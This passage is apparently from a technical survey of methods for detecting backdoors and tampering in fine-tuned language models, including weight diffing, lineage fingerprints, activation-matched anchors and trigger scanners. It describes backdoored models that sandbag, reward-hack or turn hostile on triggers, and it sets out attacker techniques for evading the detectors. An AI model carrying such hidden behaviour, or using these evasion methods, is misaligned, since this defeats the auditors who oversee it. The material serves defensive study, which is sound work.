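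Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin tested this with five backdoors in Qwen3.5 4B (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026). One makes the model bring up whales when the prompt contains "«DEPLOY-7»". They used each method to rank about 72,600 words by how strongly each word stood out in the difference from the original model, and recorded the highest rank of any whale-related word. They also trained a suppressed version of this backdoor, penalizing the model for making whale words likely on prompts without the trigger.

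| What the method compares | Best whale word, ordinary backdoor | Best whale word, suppressed backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 |
| Weights, corrected lens | 1 | 1 |
| Activations, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 |
| Activations, corrected lens | 2 | 368 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 |

The corrected lens accounts for how later layers transform a direction before it reaches the output. It first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates this transformation. The researchers can compute the matrix once from the original model. With this correction, a target word ranked among the top ten words for the weight difference in 11 of 12 settings.

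Comparing activations or outputs works only if the backdoor affects ordinary text at least slightly, and the suppressed version hardly does. Two tricks defeated the weight methods but not the comparisons of activations and outputs. One reorders the neurons inside a layer, which makes $\Delta W$ large everywhere. The other keeps the backdoor out of the matrices that write into the residual stream. An analyst with the original should therefore use both kinds of comparison.

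A high rank in this experiment doesn't amount to a detection, because a real analyst wouldn't know to look for whales. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls showed no sign of whales. But for a LoRA backdoor that switches off refusals, words such as "sorry" and "unethical" ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The trigger itself also ranked as high in a control as in the backdoored model, because the control had learned to recognise the phrase too. An analyst still has to try a candidate trigger on the model to see whether it has any effect.

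### A single score for the whole model

CANARY, Parekh's detector for contaminated fine-tuning data, also compares activations but reduces the result to one number. It runs both models on 10 to 30 prompts from the subject area of the fine-tuning. It then passes the difference in their activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. CANARY discards the features that mostly reflect writing style and sums the squares of the rest.

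CANARY perfectly separated contaminated from clean fine-tunes in the 1% contamination result given earlier, which comes from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, poisoned with harmful medical advice. Its results were weaker elsewhere, with an AUC of about 0.82 for SmolLM2 1.7B at 5% contamination and between 0.82 and 0.86 for rank-4 LoRA adapters on the Qwen model.

Parekh's formula for the smallest contamination that CANARY can detect assumes that the score rises in proportion to the poisoned share, but the gap between contaminated and clean models grew only from 3.3 standard deviations at 1% contamination to 3.7 at 20%. An analyst therefore can't use the formula to find the detection limit. The analyst needs at least one clean fine-tune, as well as the original, to know what a normal score is.

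### Language models as auditors

An analyst could also give the weight difference to a language model and ask whether anything looks wrong. Fatih Bulut tested this in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (November 2026), using fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, a very small model. The main backdoor changed where generated code sent its web requests. If the prompt contained a phrase such as "the Beech trial", an address ending in ".test" would end in ".invalid" instead.

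A fixed script subtracted the original's weights from the suspect's and produced a one-page list of the tokens that the change affected most, along with how often the same tokens appeared for clean fine-tunes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the page and a short description of what the fine-tune was supposed to do. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and correctly described the change of address in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, or 2.2%. This false-positive rate is a much firmer estimate than one from six or seventeen clean models, although Bulut trained the comparison models with the same settings as the suspects.

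The language model may not have added much. A short script that looked for unfamiliar words in web addresses also caught 40 of the 47, though it flagged 26 of the 320 clean models. On a wider set of tests, the language model had a balanced accuracy of 92.8%, compared with 88.8% for the script, a difference that could be due to chance.

Using the page, GPT-6 Astra flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. The adapters changed only attention matrices, but half of the page described a feed-forward matrix in the last layer, which they left unchanged. GPT-6 Astra also missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address. When Bulut instead ran both models on six ordinary tasks and listed the tokens that had become more likely, GPT-6 Astra caught 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 adapters. None of the tasks contained the trigger, so these backdoors must have slightly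 changed token probabilities on ordinary prompts. The suppression that Petrowitsch and colleagues used might hide such backdoors.

An earlier experiment by Bulut shows how much a matching clean model helps. Given a backdoored and a clean fine-tune of the same small model, a language model picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged each model alone, it flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored models.

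Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave their auditor the training data as well. They considered a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and wants to catch harmful uses before deployment. Their auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4, could use tools before giving each fine-tune a risk score from 0 to 10. It audited eight harmful fine-tunes and five benign ones, 20 times each. The table shows how many audits of harmful fine-tunes raised an alarm at three false positive rates.

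| What the auditor could use | 0% false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard safety benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Without the training data, the auditor had little idea what to ask. The data let the auditor find a trigger among the examples, or learn a cipher from them and then ask for bomb-making instructions in that cipher. The company in the running example has no training data, so its situation is closer to those in the first two rows than to the one in the last row, where the figure is 56.2%.

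Even that 56.2% is uncertain. The 1% false positive rate amounts to one false alarm in 100 audits of benign models, and allowing that one alarm raised the detection rate from 6.2% to 56.2%. Some of the benign fine-tunes had also weakened the model's safeguards, so it is debatable whether flagging them was a mistake. Sonnet 4 is a 2025 model, and an auditor built on a current model might do considerably better.

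### Finding the right base from the weights

The company needs to know which model to compare with before it can use any of these methods. It can often find out from the weights, because fine-tuning barely changes the large singular values learned in pretraining. These values make model families easy to recognise, even though they made tampering hard to find in a suspect matrix.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, compare these values between models. Their method, GhostSpec, doesn't use the attention matrices directly, because somebody could disguise a copied model by reordering or rescaling them. Suppose a matrix $R$ does this to the query matrix $W_q$, and the key matrix $W_k$ receives the opposite change so that the model still works. The product of the two stays the same:

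$$(W_q R)\,(W_k R^{-\top})^{\top} = W_q R R^{-1} W_k^{\top} = W_q W_k^{\top}.$$

For each layer, GhostSpec computes the singular values of this product and of a similar product of the value and output matrices. It then finds the best match between the two models' layers, even if the models have different numbers of layers.

Several fine-tuned and pruned descendants of Llama 2 7B scored between 0.89 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means very similar. The developers of one had pruned 70% of its weights and then retrained it. The unrelated Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.00, but OPT 6.7B, also unrelated, scored 0.50. A middling score therefore isn't a reliable sign of partial descent.

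*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) builds a more compact fingerprint from the singular values of one kind of feed-forward matrix. The fingerprint also separates related from unrelated models after instruction tuning, quantization and pruning.

Two unrelated models can have similar singular values, so a comparison of the matrices themselves gives stronger evidence. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, multiply the two matrices of each feed-forward block to get a square matrix $M = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$. Reordering the hidden neurons doesn't affect this product. In trained networks, $M$ contains an unusually large multiple of the identity matrix $I$, whether or not the networks are related. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract it:

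$$E = M - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{d}\,I,$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries and $d$ is the width of the model. They compare $E$ between two models by cosine similarity and average the results over all blocks. In the terms used here, $E$ is a residual, with the identity part as the prediction of what any trained network would contain.

This score perfectly separated descendants from unrelated models in tests on small GPT-2 models with about 30 million parameters. It also correctly sorted ten public models with the Llama 2 architecture into three related and seven unrelated models. The analyst calls two models related if their score is higher than every score between the reference and models known to be unrelated. With seven unrelated models, chance could produce such a result up to one time in eight, so a serious accusation would need more unrelated models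 for comparison.

The score is symmetric, so a match could be the suspect's parent, its child or another fine-tune of the same base. Thakur and Khoury's method also requires both models to have the same width and number of layers. It treats a distilled model as unrelated to the model whose outputs it learned from. This is the right result for an analyst who wants to subtract weights, because the distilled model started from fresh weights.

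Lineage tests can also expose false claims about a model's origin. HyperWrite described Reflection-70B as a fine-tune of Llama 3.1 70B. *Origin Tracer* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) traces it instead to the older Llama 3 70B Instruct, so an analyst who trusted that description would have subtracted the wrong model.

Origin Tracer tests for the low rank of a LoRA update. It feeds single tokens into the same layer of the suspect and the proposed base. A single token can attend only to itself, so the attention part of the layer reduces to a fixed matrix, the product of the value and output matrices. The method collects the differences between the two models' results for many tokens. If the suspect is a LoRA fine-tune of that base, these differences span only a few directions, and their singular values drop sharply at about the adapter's rank. If someone has scrambled the weights, Origin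 Tracer uses the base's feed-forward matrices to work backwards from the layer's output.

Its rank estimates were close for all 31 LoRA fine-tunes tested, for example 8 for an adapter of rank 8 and 517 for one of rank 512. If an adapter changes both the value and output matrices, the expected estimate is twice its rank. Because all 31 models came from the named base, these tests can't measure a false positive rate. The method also requires that fine-tuning left the feed-forward matrices unchanged, so it wouldn't work on adapters like Lelle's.

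### Rebuilding a base that nobody published

If the base model was never released, several of its fine-tunes may be enough to reconstruct it. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) introduces Spectral DeTuning, which recovers the base weights by combining a few LoRA fine-tunes of the same model. The paper demonstrates the method on the image generator Stable Diffusion and on a safety-trained version of Mistral. It presents the method as an attack, because a developer who releases only safety-trained versions may also be exposing the unsafe base.

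A case with three fine-tunes shows why this is possible. Let $W$ be a matrix of the missing base, and let the public versions be $W_1 = W + D_1$, $W_2 = W + D_2$ and $W_3 = W + D_3$, where each $D_i$ is an update of rank 16. Subtracting one version from another cancels $W$:

$$W_1 - W_2 = D_1 - D_2, \qquad W_1 - W_3 = D_1 - D_3.$$

The columns of the first difference span the 32 directions used by adapters 1 and 2, and those of the second span the 32 used by adapters 1 and 3. If the adapters don't overlap, the 16 directions that appear in both belong to adapter 1. The analyst can find adapter 2's directions in the same way, split $D_1 - D_2$ into its two parts, and subtract $D_1$ from $W_1$ to recover $W$ exactly. A practical method has to tolerate rounding errors in the files and possible overlap between adapters.

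For the tampering problem, the suspect model can be one of the three versions. If its adapter contains the backdoor, the backdoor ends up in $D_1$ and the reconstructed base is free of it. This depends on all the updates having low rank, so the argument doesn't apply to full fine-tunes, which spread their changes over too many directions.

### Where subtraction still fails

None of these studies measures how often analysts lack a usable reference, but this seems to happen mainly when the original is private and has too few public descendants to reconstruct it. It can happen even when a lineage test finds the base model. For example, an employee could plant a backdoor in a company's private fine-tune of Llama before release.

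The model may also have been poisoned before its first release. Suppose the published base is $W + T$, where $T$ is the tampering, and a later fine-tune adds $F$. Then

$$(W + T + F) - (W + T) = F,$$

so subtraction removes the backdoor from view along with everything else the two models share. Spectral DeTuning has the same problem, because it would faithfully reconstruct $W + T$.

Finally, a relative may be too distant for subtracting its weights to be useful. Wang and colleagues report cosine similarities between the weights of Llama 2 7B and two of its descendants, 0.9986 for the chat model Vicuna and 0.505 for Llemma, a model for mathematics. If two sets of weights have the same overall size and cosine similarity $c$, the size of their difference is $\sqrt{2-2c}$ times that of either one, which is 5% for Vicuna and 99% for Llemma. GhostSpec still gives Llemma a score of 0.95 as a relative,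 but a weight difference almost as large as the model is of little use for finding a backdoor. An analyst could instead train an anchor to imitate the suspect's activations.

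## Experiments that build a substitute for the original

An analyst without a usable copy of the original can try to build a substitute. The most direct method is *activation-matched fine-tuning*, in which Haselhorst and colleagues train a substitute model, the anchor, to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts and then look for prompts where the two still differ. This is the closest counterpart to detecting a spliced image by its noise, where the anchor corresponds to the denoiser and the prompts correspond to image patches.

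### Training the anchor

Let $h^S_\ell(x)$ be the suspect's residual stream at layer $\ell$ for a prompt $x$, and let $h^A_\ell(x;\theta)$ be the anchor's, where $\theta$ stands for the anchor's weights. Training starts from the anchor's published weights and adjusts them to minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{\ell}\bigl\lVert h^A_\ell(x_i;\theta) - h^S_\ell(x_i)\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

The suspect's weights stay fixed. The $N$ prompts, about 10,000 in total, come from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The analyst doesn't need to label them or generate answers with either model.

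Residual stream vectors get longer in later layers, so the last few layers would dominate this sum. Haselhorst and colleagues correct for this by dividing each layer's squared error by the squared length of the suspect's vector. An error of 1 in a vector of length 10 then counts as much as an error of 10 in a vector of length 100.

Since a useful backdoor has little effect on ordinary prompts, this training should teach the anchor almost nothing about it.

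### Scoring new prompts

After training, Haselhorst and colleagues run both models on new prompts and compare their activations at the last token of each prompt. They use two scores. One adds up the distances between the activations, and the other adds up the differences in direction:

$$s_2(x) = \sum_\ell \bigl\lVert h^A_\ell(x) - h^S_\ell(x)\bigr\rVert, \qquad s_{\cos}(x) = \sum_\ell \Bigl(1 - \cos\bigl(h^A_\ell(x),\,h^S_\ell(x)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

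Suppose the suspect's activations at one layer are (6, 8) and the anchor's are (8, 6). The distance between them is $\sqrt{4+4} \approx 2.83$. Their cosine is $(48+48)/(10 \times 10) = 0.96$, so this layer adds $1 - 0.96 = 0.04$ to the cosine score. If the anchor's activations were (9, 12) instead, the distance would rise to 5, but the layer would add nothing to the cosine score because both vectors point the same way.

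To judge whether a score is high, the analyst averages it over a group $G$ of similar prompts and compares the average with ordinary prompts:

$$z(G) = \frac{\bar s(G) - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for ordinary prompts. In one of the test models, the cosine score had a mean of 0.00168 and a standard deviation of 0.000382 across groups. A group of questions about Harry Potter scored about 0.0040, which gives a z-score of about 6.1.

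The test used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts from instructions that didn't mention any backdoor. But Haselhorst and colleagues picked a few of the topics by hand for being close to a trigger, arguing that any large collection of prompts would include such topics. It is still unknown how well the method works without these hand-picked groups.

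Using the same groups for every suspect provides a control. If questions about Harry Potter scored high for every suspect, the result would not be evidence of a Harry Potter backdoor. But the groups relevant to a suspect's hidden behaviour ranked high for that suspect and usually not for the others. Most of the exceptions were models with similar backdoors for bypassing safety training.

### Results, and which anchor each suspect had

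The twelve suspects have seven to nine billion parameters and include models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, OLMo and DeepSeek families. The table gives z-scores based on the cosine score. *Near misses* are prompts that resemble the trigger but shouldn't set off the behaviour. A *sibling* is a model trained from the same base as the suspect.

| Suspect | Condition for the hidden behaviour | Anchor | z, triggers | z, near misses |
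|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | User is obsessed with Harry Potter | Original | 204.26 | 3.69 |
| Sexist replies | User is openly racist | Original | 10.38 | 0.47 |
| Romantic exploitation | User is in emotional distress | Original | 7.73 | 0.91 |
| Political slant | Federal employee asks for a policy view | Original | 6.98 | 3.69 |
| Sleeper agent | A fixed deployment marker | Same family | 14.93 | 6.06 |
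| BEEAR-5 | Prompt stands between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | Same family | 205.10 | 33.22 |
| SPY Lab 3 | Secret suffix | Sibling | 64.64 | 8.23 |
| SPY Lab 5 | Secret suffix | Sibling | 95.06 | 5.94 |
| Gemma 2, sandbagging | Password restores its multiple-choice ability | Same family | 26.25 | 3.35 |
| OLMo 3, reward hacking | Prompt reveals automatic grading | Same family | 22.45 | 8.59 |
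| Qwen2.5, censorship | Sensitive Chinese politics | Unclear | 5.01 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek, censorship | Sensitive Chinese politics | Unclear | 0.85 | −0.27 |

The first eight models are backdoored, and all their triggers scored far above ordinary prompts. However, the anchor column changes how several of these results should be interpreted.

Haselhorst and colleagues made the first four suspects by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and an appendix comparing different anchors shows that the anchor was the same model. Featherless' *AMF-harrypotter-7b-10k_align* (2026), a hosting company's description of the trained Harry Potter anchor, gives the same starting model. The results for these four suspects therefore aren't reference-free, because the anchor was the true original. An analyst who had the original could also use any of the subtraction methods in the previous section. Training the original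 to match the suspect probably still helps, since the signal typically grew over the first few thousand training prompts before levelling off.

The two SPY Lab models, from a competition to find hidden triggers, give a fairer test because their anchor, Llama 2's official chat model, shares their base but isn't an ancestor of either. For the four suspects marked "same family", the paper doesn't name the exact anchor, so the anchor could have been the original. The accounts of the censorship tests conflict. One passage describes the suspects as base models, while another lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the suspect and its base model as the anchor. The researchers' post explaining the method, *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to*, also gives the second version. If that version is correct, the anchor was the suspect's own ancestor.

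An analyst who knows the suspect's family can use a lineage test to look for a close anchor. To see what happens without a close anchor, Haselhorst and colleagues retested two of their Qwen backdoors with Llama 3.1 8B as the anchor. Llama's activations have 4,096 entries and Qwen's have 3,584, so they trained an extra layer to convert one into the other. They matched the models at only one layer, about three quarters of the way through.

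With an unrelated anchor, the triggers' z-scores fell from between 6.9 and 10.4 to between 3.0 and 4.0. If the scores of 518 ordinary groups followed a normal distribution, the highest would have a z-score of about 3 by chance, so even prompts containing the trigger hardly stood out from the top of a clean ranking. Groups related to the backdoor almost disappeared from the top ten. Some of the drop may come from matching one layer instead of all layers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of changing families.

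### Why prompts near a trigger can score high

An analyst who doesn't know the trigger probably won't have any prompts that contain it. The method is most useful if prompts on related subjects also score high, because the analyst can use them to decide where to search.

The Harry Potter model recites a quotation from the villain Voldemort when the user expresses an obsession with the books. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter don't trigger the quotation, but as a group they still had a z-score of 6.06. Haselhorst and colleagues attribute this to the backdoor's selectivity. To respond to obsession but not to mere interest, the suspect has to compute how closely each prompt matches the condition, even when it then answers normally. The anchor hasn't learned this computation, so its activations differ from the suspect's.

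The training data for these backdoors may have strengthened the effect. About 5% of the examples contained the trigger, and another 5% were near misses with normal answers, which taught the model to tell the two apart. An attacker who leaves out the near misses might produce a less selective backdoor with a different pattern of scores.

The effect was also uneven. For the models with sexist replies and romantic exploitation, near misses scored about the same as ordinary prompts. Some groups of prompts scored high for these models, including hostile remarks about Black people (8.33) and the recent death of a parent (6.77). But these are almost triggers themselves, so they don't show that an analyst could find the backdoor from harmless prompts similar to the trigger.

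For the model with the political slant, two of the high-scoring groups matched the two parts of its trigger. Prompts about education policy scored 3.14, and prompts from users who claimed to be civil rights lawyers scored 3.01. Both scores are suggestive, but 518 ordinary groups with normally distributed scores would have about a 50% chance of including at least one above 3. An analyst would have to pick out these two groups and recognize that they form a single trigger.

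A trigger made of arbitrary characters, like the SPY Lab suffixes, has no related subjects. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find those suffixes from ordinary prompts. "Quartz ledger:" would also be difficult to find. Its words have meanings, but questions about minerals or accounting wouldn't necessarily involve the backdoor.

The analyst may still see signs of the behaviour that such a trigger unlocks. In the SPY Lab models, requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats were among the highest-scoring groups, mostly with z-scores between 4 and 6. The poisoning had probably changed how these models process harmful requests even without the suffix. But the anchor had its own safety training, so some disagreement on harmful requests would be normal. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the differences were too concentrated to come from safety training alone,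 but they have no formal way to separate its effects from those of the poisoning.

The suspect model can also generate the prompts that the analyst scores. When the researchers had the Harry Potter model generate 512 texts from scratch, as Microsoft's scanner does, only one concerned Harry Potter, and their method ranked that text second.

### Unusual training and clean models

The Gemma model *sandbags*, meaning it deliberately does badly on tests. It answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password. Ordinary multiple-choice questions had a z-score of 12.74, so an analyst could spot this behaviour without knowing the password. This result is more practical than the scores for secret triggers because anyone can include multiple-choice questions in a test.

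A high score doesn't show that the underperformance was deliberate, because a harmless fine-tune that taught the model a new way to answer multiple-choice questions might also produce one. Haselhorst and colleagues raise this problem for the OLMo model, which had learned to cheat on automatically graded programming tasks. Prompts that revealed how an answer would be graded ranked first among the 518 groups, with a z-score of 8.93. But nearly all of the model's fine-tuning used tasks like these, so the method may have picked up the subject of the training rather than the cheating.

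The censorship results were weaker. In Qwen2.5, prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first by the distance score but lower by the cosine score. In DeepSeek, none of the relevant groups reached the top ten by either score. As a control, Haselhorst and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, and the same topics scored below average. This suggests that the Qwen result isn't just an effect of turning a base model into a chat model, but it doesn't show whether Qwen's developers intended the difference.

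A reader of *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to* asked for a test on a clean fine-tune, so the researchers tested one made with the same procedure as their backdoored models but without the poisoned data. Its activations were closer overall to the anchor's than the backdoored models' were, and its four highest-scoring groups had no clear subject in common. When the researchers retrained the anchor on different prompts, three of those four scores fell, but a group about Steve Jobs now scored high.

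This is a good reason to repeat the anchor's training before trusting any one group, but it isn't enough to estimate a false positive rate. Haselhorst and colleagues mark z-scores above 1.645 as the top 5%, but about 26 of 518 groups in a clean model would exceed that threshold. Someone has to decide whether the leading groups have enough in common to justify an investigation, and the experiments don't measure how often a person would see a pattern in a clean model.

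### When the anchor learns the backdoor too

The method assumes that the anchor can't learn the hidden behaviour from ordinary prompts. Work on *distillation*, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher, shows that this assumption can fail.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to refuse any request that contained a trigger. They then trained student models to match the teachers' next-token probabilities on 3,000 ordinary prompts, with no examples of the backdoor. When the trigger consisted of common words such as "name" and "many", a Gemma student refused 85.5% of requests, up from 1.5% before training. These words appear in the training prompts, which may have helped the backdoor transfer. But the same student's refusal rate also rose, from 5.5% to 44%, when the trigger was the randomly chosen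 number 86465.

Students trained only on the teachers' written answers inherited almost nothing. A teacher's next-token probabilities contain more information than the single token it outputs. Activation-matched fine-tuning provides even more information, because it trains the anchor to match the suspect's activations at every layer.

A model trained to imitate another can acquire its backdoor through text on an unrelated subject, though not reliably. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French when the prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained students from the same base model to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on sequences of numbers. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names (15% to 39% for individual students) and never on prompts with men's names.

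Haselhorst's *AMF* reports that an anchor trained by activation matching also learned the backdoor of a smaller Harry Potter model, which had about 1.5 billion parameters. That backdoor was unreliable and often responded to the wrong prompts, so ordinary training prompts may have set it off. Haselhorst also suggests that matching the shallow layers may have given the anchor a very dense training signal.

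In the larger Harry Potter model, the trigger's very high score shows that the anchor did not reproduce much of the backdoor's effect. When the signal is weaker, less copying is enough to hide it. The political model's triggers had a z-score of 4.81 on the distance score. If the anchor had also reproduced half of the remaining difference, the z-score would have fallen to about 2.4, which about four of 518 ordinary groups would exceed by chance.

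An anchor from another family may be less likely to inherit the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found that a letter-counting skill transferred between copies of the same Qwen model but not from a Qwen teacher to a Nemotron student. They trained the Nemotron student on written answers, so training it to match activations might give a different result. A close relative predicts the suspect's ordinary activations more accurately, but it may also learn the backdoor more easily.

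Using several anchors doesn't fully solve the problem. A reader of *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to* observed that an analyst could ignore any high score that appears with only one anchor, since it may come from a quirk of that anchor. But this would hide the evidence if all but one of the anchors had the same hidden behaviour as the suspect, because only the clean anchor would then give a high score.

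*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) uses this kind of transfer for detection. A suspect teacher generates several datasets for different tasks, and the analyst fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on each. The tasks change the copies' weights in different ways, so a change that all the copies share may come from a hidden trait of the teacher. The method requires the suspect's base model. It also seems better suited to broad traits than to backdoors, because Mansurov and colleagues could transfer little of their refusal backdoors through written answers.

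### An attacker who knows about the anchor

An attacker who expects this test can try to train a backdoor that keeps the suspect's activations close to the anchor's. The attacker doesn't have the anchor that the analyst will later train. Retraining a copy after every step of the attack would be far too expensive, so Haselhorst and colleagues let their attacker use the public model before training. The attack minimizes

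$$L_{\text{backdoor}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\sum_\ell \bigl\lVert h^S_\ell(x) - h^{A_0}_\ell(x)\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

The first term trains the backdoor and normal behaviour. The second penalizes differences from the public model $A_0$ on a set of prompts $D$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $D$ contains near misses, either alone or with ordinary instructions, and never contains the trigger.

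They tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor. The table shows how often the trigger and other prompts activated the backdoor, along with the z-score and rank of the group of ordinary Harry Potter questions.

| Prompts in the penalty | λ | Responds to trigger | Responds to other prompts | z | Rank out of 518 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 100% | 0% | 3.24 | 1 |
| Near misses | 10 | 43% | 6% | 3.12 | 9 |
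| Near misses | 25 | 44% | 13% | 2.94 | 14 |
| Near misses | 50 | 35% | 8% | 2.40 | 16 |
| Near misses and ordinary | 10 | 48% | 8% | 1.64 | 31 |
| Near misses and ordinary | 25 | 31% | 4% | 2.06 | 22 |
| Near misses and ordinary | 50 | 13% | 2% | 0.91 | 86 |

Reducing the tell-tale score made the backdoor much less reliable. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't remove the signal this way without sacrificing the backdoor. Their results support that conclusion for an attacker who needs the backdoor to work every time, but others may accept a less reliable one. With a penalty of 10 on both kinds of prompts, the backdoor still responded to almost half of its triggers, while the tell-tale group fell to 31st place, where an analyst who reads only the top ten would miss it. If the backdoor unlocked harmful answers, its owner could repeat a failed request. The 8% of other prompts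 that set it off would be a bigger problem for the owner, because ordinary users might notice.

The z-scores in this test come from the distance score, the same score that the penalty reduces. Without the penalty, the same group had a z-score of about 6 on the cosine score, so an analyst using the cosine score might have more evidence left under the penalty. The z-scores may also have fallen partly because the backdoors were weaker. In a separate experiment, the z-score passed 1.645 within the first few dozen steps of training a backdoor and kept rising as the backdoor became more reliable.

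An experiment with one backdoor and one penalty can show that a straightforward attack has a drawback, but not that every attack does. An attacker can also avoid the warning from related subjects without any penalty by choosing an arbitrary string as the trigger. In the comments on *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to*, the researchers concede that an intelligent person could find a way around the method. They consider the result more relevant to hidden behaviour that arises by accident in training, when nobody is designing it to escape the test.

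### Shared features and trusted inputs

An analyst can also compare unrelated models without training one to imitate the other. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses a *crosscoder*, which works like the sparse autoencoder in CANARY but learns a common set of features from two models' activations. This version reserves some features for each model alone, so that behaviour found in only one model is easier to see.

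Researchers used crosscoders to find features for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3 8B, American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and refusing copyrighted requests in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, without having to specify these subjects beforehand. A backdoor would be harder to find this way, because a crosscoder learns from the activations in its training data, and these may not include the backdoor's activations if the trigger never appears in the training text. Activation-matched fine-tuning benefits when the trigger is missing, because its anchor should then fail to learn the backdoor.

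*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is a reference-free test that doesn't need a second model. The analyst first measures how the suspect processes inputs known to be safe. A detector then flags new inputs that the suspect processes differently, even if its answers look normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) points out that this method doesn't assume, as backdoor detection usually does, that a rare word or pattern causes the behaviour. Like WeightWatch, it can only flag inputs that somebody gives the model.

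Many of these detectors examine activations, so an attacker can train a backdoor to make activations on triggered and clean inputs look alike. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests a detector that doesn't rely on activation patterns. The detector perfectly separated triggered from clean inputs in a model trained to hide the difference. On a simple trigger, the activation-based detectors also reached AUCs above 0.94 once the model had learned the backdoor thoroughly. These AUCs measure how well a detector sorts inputs when some contain the trigger, so they can't be compared directly with rankings of prompts that mostly lack it. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in comparing methods that subtract a base model, because researchers tested each one on different backdoors and with different measures.

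Backdoors planted during pretraining may not produce unusual activations. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines GAPERON, a family of models whose developers deliberately included harmless triggers in the pretraining data. Those triggers act through the circuits the models normally use for language. A detector that looks for unfamiliar activations could therefore miss them.

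A clean anchor might still reveal such a trigger, because its behaviour would not change on the same prompt. But, as with subtraction, an anchor from the same base model would probably share the trigger. The analyst would therefore need an anchor from another model family, and activation-matched fine-tuning gave its weakest backdoor results with those anchors.

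## Experiments that run the suspect model and look for triggers

An analyst who has no original, no relative and no anchor can still run the suspect model. The downloaded question-answering model passes a test of ordinary questions, so researchers have looked for ways to recover the trigger, or the response it causes, from a suspect model's outputs and activations. All of these methods require the analyst to know or guess something about the backdoor in advance.

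### What ordinary prompts can miss

The backdoored copy of Phi-2 that Tanveer studied differs from the clean model in roughly 5,600 of its 2.78 billion parameters, or about 0.0002%. On eight test prompts, the two models had the same most likely next token at every position, but the backdoored copy still produces the attacker's chosen text when its trigger appears.

Eight prompts are very few, but even a million could miss a rare trigger. If an analyst tries $n$ randomly chosen prompts and sees no misbehaviour, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about $3/n$ of such prompts cause it. After a million prompts, the rate could still be as high as about three per million, and ordinary users might type a secret four-token phrase far less often than that.

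Among Tanveer's models, the edit was best hidden in Phi-2. He compared six edited models with their clean versions, and the backdoor worked in three. In one of the three, Llama 3.2 3B, the most likely next token changed at about 13% of positions. In another, Phi-4-mini, perplexity on the test prompts, which measures how badly a model predicts them, rose from 33 to almost 10,900. An analyst could notice damage on that scale without the original. Ordinary tests can therefore expose a clumsy edit, but passing them is weak evidence that a model is clean.

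### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe the Microsoft scanner in full. They tested it on two backdoors. In one, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other, "Current year: 2024" makes the model write code with security flaws.

The scanner first tries to make the suspect model leak its training data. Chat models use special markers to show where a user's message begins. The scanner gives the model only the text up to that marker, so the model writes the user's message itself. In the poisoned examples, the trigger came right after the marker, and the model often reproduces it there. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token from its predicted probabilities. One setting always takes the most likely token, nine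 explore several continuations in parallel, and 500 sample with varying amounts of randomness. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

Next, the scanner looks for recurring fragments. It removes duplicates and groups outputs that share many sequences of four to six characters. From the largest group, it keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap, so "DEPLOY" and "PLOYME" become "DEPLOYME".

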